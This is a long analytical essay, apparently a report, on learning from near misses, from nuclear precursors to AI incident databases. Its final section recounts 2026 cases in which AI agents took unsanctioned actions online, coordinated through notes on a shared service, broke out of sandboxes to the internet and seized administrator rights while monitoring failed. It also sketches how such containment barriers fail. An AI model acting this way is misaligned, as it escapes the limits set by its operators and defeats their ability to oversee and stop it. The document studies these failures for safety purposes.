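Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactors at both plants. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve on the tank opens if the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, water escapes, the pressure falls and some of the remaining water boils. The steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge there shows a rising level even though the reactor is losing water.

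On 24 September 1977 a false signal at Davis-Besse cut off the water supply to one of the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. According to the NRC data sheet *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then failed open. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to NRC records. Emergency pumps came on to replace the lost water, but the operators interfered with them, apparently because they trusted the pressurizer gauge. After 20 to 25 minutes somebody realised that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve. The reactor had been running at 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

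Derivan, who wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, was the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse that day. The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 began almost exactly the same way, with a relief valve stuck open. But the Three Mile Island reactor was running at close to full power, and its operators took much longer to find the fault. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that they cut the emergency flow of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared that the system was filling up completely. The leak went on for more than two hours. Water no longer covered much of the core, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

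A draft report by the NRC's own inquiry names several people who had seen the danger (excerpt enclosed in Denton, 1980). Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, urged managers in November 1977 to revise the instructions on stopping the emergency pumps. A colleague in the department responsible for operators' procedures judged the event by its harm, sending back a sarcastic memo that said the Davis-Besse crew had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well (Devanney, *A Little Background*).

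Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, tried again in February 1978. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), he called the matter "a serious concern" and insisted that the pumps keep running at full flow until they could offset the reactor's heat. The President's Commission also quotes an internal memo in which a Babcock & Wilcox engineer judged it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core.

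Warnings also came from outside the company. Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out why the pressurizer gauge could mislead operators, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in April 1978. At the NRC, Thomas Novak signed a note in January 1978 asking reviewers to check what operators were told about stopping the pumps, but the note concerned future plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, raised concerns through official channels and, in March 1979, the month of the accident, took some of them to two of the commissioners in person.

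None of this reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the warning from inside Babcock & Wilcox "fell between the cracks". The company took nine months to answer Michelson's analysis and never passed the concern on to its customers. It also did not tell them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants. Three Mile Island was also badly prepared to receive a warning. The staff who sorted reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and the training department gave one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

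The plant itself had a warning about a year before the accident, when its relief valve stuck open. The plant responded by installing an indicator light in the control room, but the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, not that the valve had closed. During the accident, the operators relied on the light and thought the valve was closed when it was still open.

A stricter reporting rule would not have helped here, because Davis-Besse reported its event and both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated it. Engineers drew the right lesson without calculating any probability, but no one was responsible for making sure operators at other plants heard it.

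### How close Davis-Besse came

The NRC later gave the September 1977 event a score of one in a thousand, just high enough to count as significant. That December, a test at the same plant showed that operators could not control either of two emergency feedwater pumps, and the NRC scored this at 3 in 100, thirty times as high. The NRC lists eight significant precursors for 1977. The September event most resembled the coming accident, but it shares the lowest score with three others, so anyone reviewing the list from the highest score down would have reached it late.

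A 1980 calculation helps to explain the low score. A congressman had asked how probable the event at Davis-Besse was, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), an expert body that advises the NRC, had three of its research fellows calculate it. They used the same chain of events for both plants.

| Step | Davis-Besse | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater fails (3 times a year) and the relief valve sticks open (0.03) | 0.09 a year | 0.09 a year |
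| The relief valve was in use, not already shut off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The crew cuts back the emergency pumps | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| The crew closes the block valve in time | 0.999 | |
| The crew does not close the block valve in time | | 0.125 |
| Expected frequency per reactor per year | 0.0012 | 0.00015 |

The two columns differ only in whether the crew closes the block valve. For Davis-Besse, the fellows gave each of three people a 10% chance of missing the open valve after 20 minutes, so all three would miss it one time in a thousand. The reactor at Three Mile Island was giving off more heat, which left less time, so the fellows raised each person's chance of missing the valve to 50%. All three would then miss it one time in eight.

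On these figures, a stuck valve with throttled pumps had a conditional probability of disaster of 0.001 at Davis-Besse and 0.125 at Three Mile Island. An analyst who treats the low power at Davis-Besse as fixed will score the event near 0.001, while one who treats it as luck, because the valve could have stuck at full power, will score it much nearer 0.125. The committee admitted that the probability of a past event "is ill-defined" because it depends on which other possible events the analyst groups it with. NRC analysts have sometimes counted a reactor's operating state as luck. When a hurricane cut the power to the St. Lucie plant in 1979, the reactor was shut down, but they assumed a 75% chance that the same thing could have happened while it was running. Counting the operating state as luck seems the better choice for a regulator trying to prevent the next accident, because the next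 valve may stick at any power.

Davis-Besse was also the site of the most recent significant precursor in the NRC's 2024 list. In early 2002, with the reactor shut down, an inspection revealed that coolant leaking through cracked nozzles had corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. If the lid had given way, the emergency pumps would have had to draw the escaped water back up from a sump, and analysts found that debris might have clogged the sump and that the pumps might have failed. Together, these faults gave the event a score of 6 in 1,000, six times that of the stuck valve in 1977. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes it as the most serious safety issue for American nuclear power since Three Mile Island. A severity threshold would have missed it, because the corrosion had hurt nobody and caused no emergency.

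### When barriers fail together

The fellows' calculation multiplies the three crew members' chances of error together, which assumes that they decide independently. But they had the same training and were looking at the same misleading gauge. If the gauge misleads one of them, it will probably mislead them all, in which case the chance that the crew throttles the pumps is closer to 0.3, the fellows' figure for one person, than to 0.3³ = 0.027. The fellows recognized this problem, noting that the shift supervisor usually has the final say, so the three may in effect make a single decision.

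Assumptions of this kind can affect the result more than everything else in the model. According to the advisory committee, the French utility Électricité de France used standard methods to estimate the probability of the Three Mile Island accident at about 3 in 10 million. When its analysts assumed that operator errors could link the failures, the estimate rose to as much as 6 in 1,000, or 20,000 times higher.

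The NRC's list includes many such common-cause failures. At the Kewaunee plant in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers on all the emergency feedwater pumps. At Salem in 1983, the same mechanical fault jammed both breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically, and jammed them again three days later.

This can change a score considerably. Suppose one barrier is left and it fails one time in a hundred, so the conditional probability of catastrophe is 0.01. If there is also a 10% chance that whatever defeated the earlier barriers will defeat this one too, the probability becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, about eleven times as high. In general, with *n* barriers left that each fail with probability *p*, and a chance *c* that the original cause defeats all of them, the probability is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*.

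| Barriers left | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.1001 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |

Each extra barrier makes disaster a hundred times less likely if the barriers fail independently, but further barriers soon stop helping if a shared cause can disable them together. An event that leaves three good, independent barriers working has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster, which is exactly the NRC's cut-off. With a 10% chance of a shared cause, the same event would be among the most dangerous.

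NRC analysts include common-cause failures in their models, and one aim of the programme is to improve how the models handle them. But the chance of a shared cause is much harder to estimate than a pump's failure rate, because engineers can test a pump every month. When two barriers have already failed in the same event, analysts have reason to suspect a shared cause, so the usual failure rate for the third barrier is probably too low.

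### From precursors to the frequency of accidents

Core damage is so rare that counting accidents says little about how often to expect one. Precursors offer more data. The simplest estimator adds up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors in a period and divides by the years of operation:

estimated accident frequency = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₖ*) / *T*

Here *pᵢ* is the conditional probability for event *i*, and it equals 1 for an actual accident. *T* is the number of reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

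The NRC lists 33 significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, excluding Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged. Their probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.96. American plants had run for somewhat more than 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so the estimate is roughly 0.96 / 400 = 0.0024 per reactor-year, or one damaged core in about 420 reactor-years. The programme's first report, which Sattison summarises, examined about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 0.0023 per reactor-year.

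One core had in fact suffered severe damage in that time, which is consistent with the estimate, but a single accident is also consistent with a true frequency several times higher or many times lower. The estimate also depends heavily on analysts' judgements about two of the dozens of events it includes. A fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 scored 0.4, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 scored 0.3. Together they make up nearly three quarters of the total. If analysts had given each of them 0.1, the estimated frequency would be about half as large.

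It can also count the same risk more than once. If two barriers stand between a mishap and an accident, and each independently fails one time in a hundred, then one in 10,000 such mishaps will end in an accident on average. The analyst scores all 10,000 by the rule described earlier, keeping the failures and treating the successes as luck.

| What happened | Mishaps | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
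| The first barrier held | 9,900 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| The first barrier failed and the second held | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both barriers failed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| All mishaps | 10,000 | | 2.98 |

The scores add up to almost three accidents, when only one is expected. Each score is a sensible measure of how close that event came to an accident, but adding them double counts, because the score for mishaps in which the first barrier held already includes the risk that the second one fails. An analyst can avoid this by scoring at only one stage. All 10,000 mishaps at 0.0001 each add up to one accident, and so do the 100 failures of the first barrier at 0.01 each. The NRC's rule against counting routine shutdowns removes much of the top row but leaves the overlap between the other two rows.

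The sum can also be too low, because events that analysts cannot model add nothing to it. In 1990, according to Sattison, the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 events as potentially significant but impractical to analyse. It is hard to say whether the estimate for such a year is too high or too low.

Statisticians have proposed several other estimators. Bier and Yi (1995) compared a number of them by simulation in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true accident frequency and can see how close each estimator comes to it, which is impossible with real reactors.

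A Bayesian analyst, who starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence arrives, can also learn from the barriers that held. Suppose a plant has ten near misses in ten years, then five in the next year, and the last barrier holds in all five. The estimated rate of near misses rises from 1 a year to 15/11, or 1.36, but the barrier's estimated chance of failure falls. If the earlier evidence was equivalent to one failure in 100 trials, that chance falls only to 1 in 105, and the expected number of accidents a year rises from 0.01 to 0.013. If it was equivalent to one failure in ten trials, the chance falls to 1 in 15, and expected accidents a year fall from 0.1 to 0.091.

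A year with more near misses than usual can be good or bad news, depending on how much the analyst already knew about the last barrier. It is good news only if whatever caused the extra near misses has not also weakened that barrier. A cut in the maintenance budget, for example, may also have weakened the barrier, so the five times it held would offer little reassurance.

### What the method needs

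A precursor analysis needs a known path to the accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full study of the risks of commercial nuclear plants, had event trees for losses of feedwater, but they were drawn for Westinghouse reactors. In Babcock & Wilcox reactors of the time, the relief valve opened whenever feedwater failed, and the trees had no branch for that valve sticking open. When the advisory committee's fellows traced the Davis-Besse event on these trees, the result was a sequence that did not damage the core. The fellows called results obtained this way "meaningless" and, already knowing what had happened at Three Mile Island, drew a new tree.

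The President's Commission noted that the study had identified small leaks as more likely than large ones and capable of the same consequences. But an analyst who scored the Davis-Besse event in 1977 with the trees then available could have concluded that it was harmless. Sattison recommends treating a noteworthy event that doesn't fit anywhere on the trees as a sign that the trees may be inadequate.

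The method also needs failure rates, which have to come from seeing equipment work and fail many times. Even in the nuclear industry, the early figures were poor. The NRC's staff told the advisory committee that pumps driven by steam turbines generally failed 10 to 100 times as often as the 1975 study had assumed. Data on human error were much scarcer, so the fellows had to use round numbers such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

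Finally, the design has to change slowly enough that data on past failures still apply to the present system. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered many changes to plants and their operation, and the estimated frequency of core damage fell from 0.0023 per reactor-year to 0.00016 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems and added protection, among other things. Sattison also warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports, because the analysts kept changing their models and their rules for selecting events. Even so, they could pool decades of experience from about a hundred reactors of two basic designs, whereas AI developers often replace a system within months.

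## Why small events can fail to warn of large ones

A regulator who collects the right type of small event, and scores each one by the barriers that failed, may still get no useful warning of a disaster. The worst losses may be so much larger than the rest that nobody can estimate them from the small ones. Familiar failures may combine in a new way. People may take a near miss as proof that the system is safe. The number of reports may also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to danger.

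### Heavy-tailed losses

Adult heights cluster around an average, and no adult is a hundred times as tall as another. Accident losses are often different. Most are modest, but a few are thousands of times as large as the typical one, and those few make up most of the total. Statisticians say that such losses have a *heavy tail*. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, or power law. If *u* is the smallest loss the model covers, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount *x* is

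P(loss > *x*) = (*u*/*x*)^α

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. When α is 1 or less, the model's average loss is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, but the average then depends mostly on that ceiling, which can't be inferred from small losses.

Extrapolating from small losses to catastrophes requires estimating α, and a small error in that estimate quickly becomes a large error in the forecast. If the smallest incidents on record cost $100,000, a regulator who wants to know what share will cost more than $1 billion has to extrapolate across four orders of magnitude.

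| Tail exponent α | Share above $1 million | Share above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.55 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 160 |

Over four orders of magnitude, an exponent of 0.8 implies about six times as many catastrophes as an exponent of 1.0, yet the two are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. Out of 100 incidents, about 16 would exceed $1 million with an exponent of 0.8 and about 10 with an exponent of 1.0, and chance often moves such a count by three or four. In general, an error of δ in the exponent changes the estimated number of catastrophes by a factor of 10^(*k*δ) over *k* orders of magnitude.

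Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, fitted this model to nuclear accidents. They estimated the cost of 174 events since 1946 that had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage, counting each death as $6 million. For events after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they estimated α at about 0.55 (the last row of the table). The 2011 Fukushima accident accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events, so the record up to 2010 contained well under half of the eventual total.

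Among nuclear accidents above $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the safety measures adopted after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. If so, a fall in moderate accidents would not show that extreme ones had become less likely. But, as the researchers acknowledge, operators may also have begun to report more of their cheaper accidents. That alone would lower the median.

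Their most disputed claim is that the largest accidents don't fit the pattern of the rest. Sornette calls such events "dragon-kings". Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, explain that if one power law covers events of every size, catastrophes are probably small events that did not stop growing. That would support the common cause hypothesis, though nobody could tell beforehand which small event would grow. A dragon-king, by contrast, results from an amplifying mechanism that is not fully active in smaller events, so investigators would learn little about it by studying those events. However, a power law is weak evidence of a shared cause, because many different mechanisms can produce one.

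The evidence for nuclear dragon-kings comes from very few accidents. Wheatley and colleagues had 15 radiation releases above their cut-off, and four of them (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) formed a cluster far above the others. A model that put these four in a separate group fitted significantly better than one that did not (p = 0.04). But the researchers chose that model after seeing the cluster, so the p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. For costs, the p-value was about 0.1, and the largest accidents lay close to the line that a power law predicts.

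Even the ordinary exponent changes with the number of events used to estimate it. In *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, Klar (2023) analysed 216 nuclear events and got an exponent of 0.49 from the 64 costliest, 0.76 from the top 31 and 0.57 from the top 13. With these exponents, the share of events above a given cost that exceed 10,000 times that cost ranges from 1 in 91 to 1 in 1,100. Forecasts have shifted too. The 2015 version of the dragon-king article gave a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and the published version (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) changed the period to 60 to 150 years.

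Insurers have tried the same extrapolation for cyberattacks and software failures, which are closer to AI. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, extracted more than 150 events with several victims each from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for cost and estimated that an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The largest event in their data was the MOVEit breach of 2023, in which criminals stole data through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Their model predicts an event ten times as large as MOVEit about every 28 years, but they count nine in the 28 years from 1998, assuming MOVEit cost $1 billion. They explain the gap by saying that most of the losses came before 2005 and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. For an event a hundred times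 as large as MOVEit, their average estimate was one every 206 years, but the standard deviation was 621 years, so the figure is close to a guess.

Heavy tails are a much smaller problem when events are measured by the safety barriers that failed instead of by the losses. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) used precursor scores to estimate how often American reactors would suffer core damage, and found that the frequency fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which accident costs could hardly have shown. Each score is a conditional probability of catastrophe and cannot exceed 1, so no single event can dominate the total as completely as Fukushima dominates total accident costs. A few high scores can still dominate, and *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) found that the severities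 of precursors follow a power law too. Precursors also don't show how bad an accident will be, so Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues had to assume an average cost of about $100 billion per damaged core to get from frequency to expected cost.

### Novel combinations of failures

Scoring a precursor requires a known path to the disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will keep producing disasters along paths nobody has identified. He thought two properties make a system prone to this. The first is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, meaning that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop the process to think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university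 is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely ruins the others.

In such a system, two or three minor failures can interact in ways the operators don't understand until the damage has spread. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it happens often. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

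Incident reports can cover only a small share of the ways minor failures can combine. If a system can suffer 100 kinds of minor failure, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. A regulator with reports of all 100 failures and 1,000 different sets of three would still have seen fewer than 1% of those sets. Most of the sets are harmless, but the regulator could not tell from the reports which ones are dangerous.

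Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example, but it is a poor example of an accident without warning, because the same failures had already combined at Davis-Besse. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues state that every major nuclear accident had a forerunner, though forerunners are easier to identify in hindsight, when investigators know which old event to look for. They also report that the regulator's models failed to capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010, so real events often follow paths missing from the event trees. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory offers no clear way to measure complexity or coupling and fits few actual disasters.

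Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some complex, tightly coupled systems have so few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), list a "preoccupation with failure" among the habits such organisations share. They describe a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

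Nobody on the carrier needed to know which accident the tool might cause. If a disaster requires three failures at once, removing any one of them prevents it, even if nobody had imagined that combination. This seems to be the best answer to Perrow, and it supports acting on small failures even when analysts cannot score them. But a crew cannot clear the sky of aircraft for every trivial fault.

The research is weaker as evidence that such habits prevent disasters, because the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan studied the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation. He found a long series of close calls, which military organisations had often explained away instead of learning from them.

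In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner drew on official inquiry reports and found that disasters usually have an *incubation period*, sometimes lasting years, in which events that contradict the accepted view of a hazard accumulate without anyone understanding what they mean. For example, in October 1966 a heap of coal mine waste slid down a hillside onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Heaps above the village had slipped in 1944 and 1963.

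According to Turner, the combination is new only to the people in charge. Different people each know part of it, or they complain and the experts dismiss them as outsiders. The delays at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island fit this well. But inquiries follow only disasters, so they cannot show how many equally worrying sets of oddities were not followed by one. A regulator also needs to know that when deciding which warnings to act on.

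### Near misses that reassure

People also misread warnings they have seen. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked participants, some of them from NASA, to judge a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one and much better than the one whose mission failed.

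In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and chose whether to drive on through bad weather or wait. Everyone had the same figures for the risk of damage. Those who also learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made the same odds feel less dangerous without changing people's estimate of them.

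When nobody knows how reliable a barrier is, safe outcomes are some reason for reassurance. But participants in the rover experiment already knew the probability of failure, so the safe drives gave them little reason to take a bigger risk.

How people describe a near miss can determine whether it makes them less or more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. Participants took fewer precautions when they saw a past event as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident report that records only "no damage" makes the first view more likely, which is one reason to ask which barriers to disaster remained.

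These were hypothetical choices, but airlines seem to behave similarly. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. It did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger, though accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a small improvement. This is a problem for incident reporting, because reporting schemes are most useful for events that airlines might not otherwise notice, and airlines apparently did not learn from near misses of that kind.

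The best-known case of false reassurance is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight, although the design allowed for none.

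Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how engineers and managers responded to the O-ring damage. They analysed it, found that the ring had sealed the joint with some margin to spare, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with this new standard instead of the original one. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. By her account, they were mostly following the rules. They recorded the damage, discussed it at formal reviews and documented their reasons for flying. More reports of O-ring damage would probably not have saved *Challenger*, since each report followed a safe landing and became part of the case for the next launch.

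The warnings did persuade some people. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying in the forecast cold, and managers overruled them. Their case was hard to make partly because the flights with O-ring damage showed no clear link to temperature, since damage had occurred on warm days as well as cool ones. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, pointed out in 1986 that the engineers and managers had left out the flights without damage, so their comparison could not show how often damage occurred at each temperature. Across all flights, damage had occurred on 3 of 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all 4 at 63°F (17°C) or below.

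### Counts without denominators

Public records of AI incidents have the same gap. The number of incidents on record is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw incident count combines the danger of each use, the amount of use and the share of incidents reported. If the count rises sixfold in a year, each use may have become six times as dangerous. Or people may be using the system four times as much and reporting three times as large a share of incidents, while the danger of each use has halved (4 × 3 × ½ = 6).

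Reporting rules alone can greatly change how many events are counted. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year. The French system classes 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, and almost none appear in the international database. Differences between countries in that database would therefore reflect its admission rules more than the reactors themselves.

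There is no general duty to report AI incidents, so public databases rely mainly on news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. Journalists also prefer to cover sudden, dramatic harm over slow or widespread harm. If an AI system hides its failures from the people who run it, the number of recorded incidents may fall while the danger grows.

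A single entry may also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nine of the twelve were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all the cases must come from the other three, which were broader accounts. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company's decision to publish a figure can therefore increase recorded harm several thousandfold in a year, regardless of how actual harm changed.

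Researchers can rarely check an AI incident database against a complete record, but they can for self-driving cars in California. Companies testing these cars must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

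Abraham and colleagues then applied the same rules to both series, sorting each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rescales this so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

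By this measure, someone with only the database would have known almost nothing about which phase the DMV's figures indicated. The test was harsh, though, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, a phase that never occurred in the DMV series, so the two could have agreed at most 46% of the time. Unlike the DMV series, the database also includes incidents outside California and incidents with Teslas, which a human driver supervises. These differences explain some of the mismatch, but a regulator who relied on the database would face them too.

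Incidents per mile can show a different trend from the raw count. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database's monthly count of incidents was flat, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues infer that the number of incidents is due to more driving rather than more danger. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with a steady rate.

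Despite these problems, some forecasters have extrapolated the database's yearly totals, projecting six to eleven times as many incidents a year by 2030. Their model assumes that growth will continue much as in recent years. When they tested it on 2022 to 2024, it did not always beat a simple average of recent years. They describe the result as a forecast of recorded incidents, and one person compiled about half of the reports in the database, so a change in that person's habits could alter the trend. The forecast may help the database's editors plan their workload, but it gives a regulator little idea of how much harm to expect, and even less of how likely a catastrophe is.

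Reading the cases in the database is more useful than counting them. Abraham and colleagues also read the self-driving reports without using the DMV's data, and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these dates matched important changes in the DMV's figures. However, the researchers already knew the industry's history, and they concede that they had found changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

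Sorting the cases by severity would help, but that is also error-prone. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to rate the harm in each of the database's incidents, and spot checks suggested that about 20% of the ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. An accurate count of AI uses would not settle the matter either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, argues that incidents per use seem to be falling while the largest losses are growing, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. The evidence for larger losses is uncertain because it comes partly from the same kind of public record. But if both trends are real, an accurate incident rate would fall while the risk of a catastrophe increased.

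## AI containment and control failures on record, and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

AI incident databases cover many kinds of problems, and only a few entries involve containment or control failures. A *containment failure* occurs when an AI system reaches networks, data or machines that its operator meant to keep off limits. A *control failure* occurs when an AI system acts against its operator's intentions and the operator does not notice or cannot promptly stop it.

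Containment and control failures weaken an operator's ability to correct an AI system or switch it off, so they can matter even when they hurt nobody. Most AI harms leave that ability intact. A model that unfairly turns down loan applicants, or a chatbot that tells a customer something false, can do serious damage while it stays where its operator put it and does its assigned job. Once somebody notices, the operator can correct it or switch it off. A false statement counts as a containment or control failure only if it hides from the operator what the system has done.

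Containment and control can each fail without the other. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), a running log of such cases, quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances in 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action online, some of it against real people. This was a failure of control but not of containment, because the institute had deliberately let the agents online. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI lost both containment and control as its barriers failed one after another.

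### From the first attempt to the restart

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. At least four of the company's own barriers separated these agents from anyone outside. OpenAI meant to keep agents on separate tasks from communicating, blocked many agents from the internet, and gave agents only limited rights on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Monitoring tools also alerted staff, who could stop a run. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the failure of each barrier.

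On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required internet files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed. This was a near miss but not yet a precursor, because the barrier held. OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing the attempt at the time or making a decision about it.

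On 12 May an agent in another run was missing a file and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they did not have to exploit a flaw. The separation between agents had failed, again apparently without anyone noticing.

By 26 May agents had passed the second barrier and reached the internet through the package service, partly with information from the notes. This time people knew. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online when they were not supposed to. OpenAI does not describe any decision to stop or escalate anything. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run used publicly exposed access keys belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on that company's site. OpenAI has no evidence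 that this contributed to the July breach.

The third barrier failed on 26 June, when agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, gained administrator rights over the package service. They kept using those rights until 4 July. The fourth barrier worked at first, as a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way through the network. But the barrier failed when the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, which continued.

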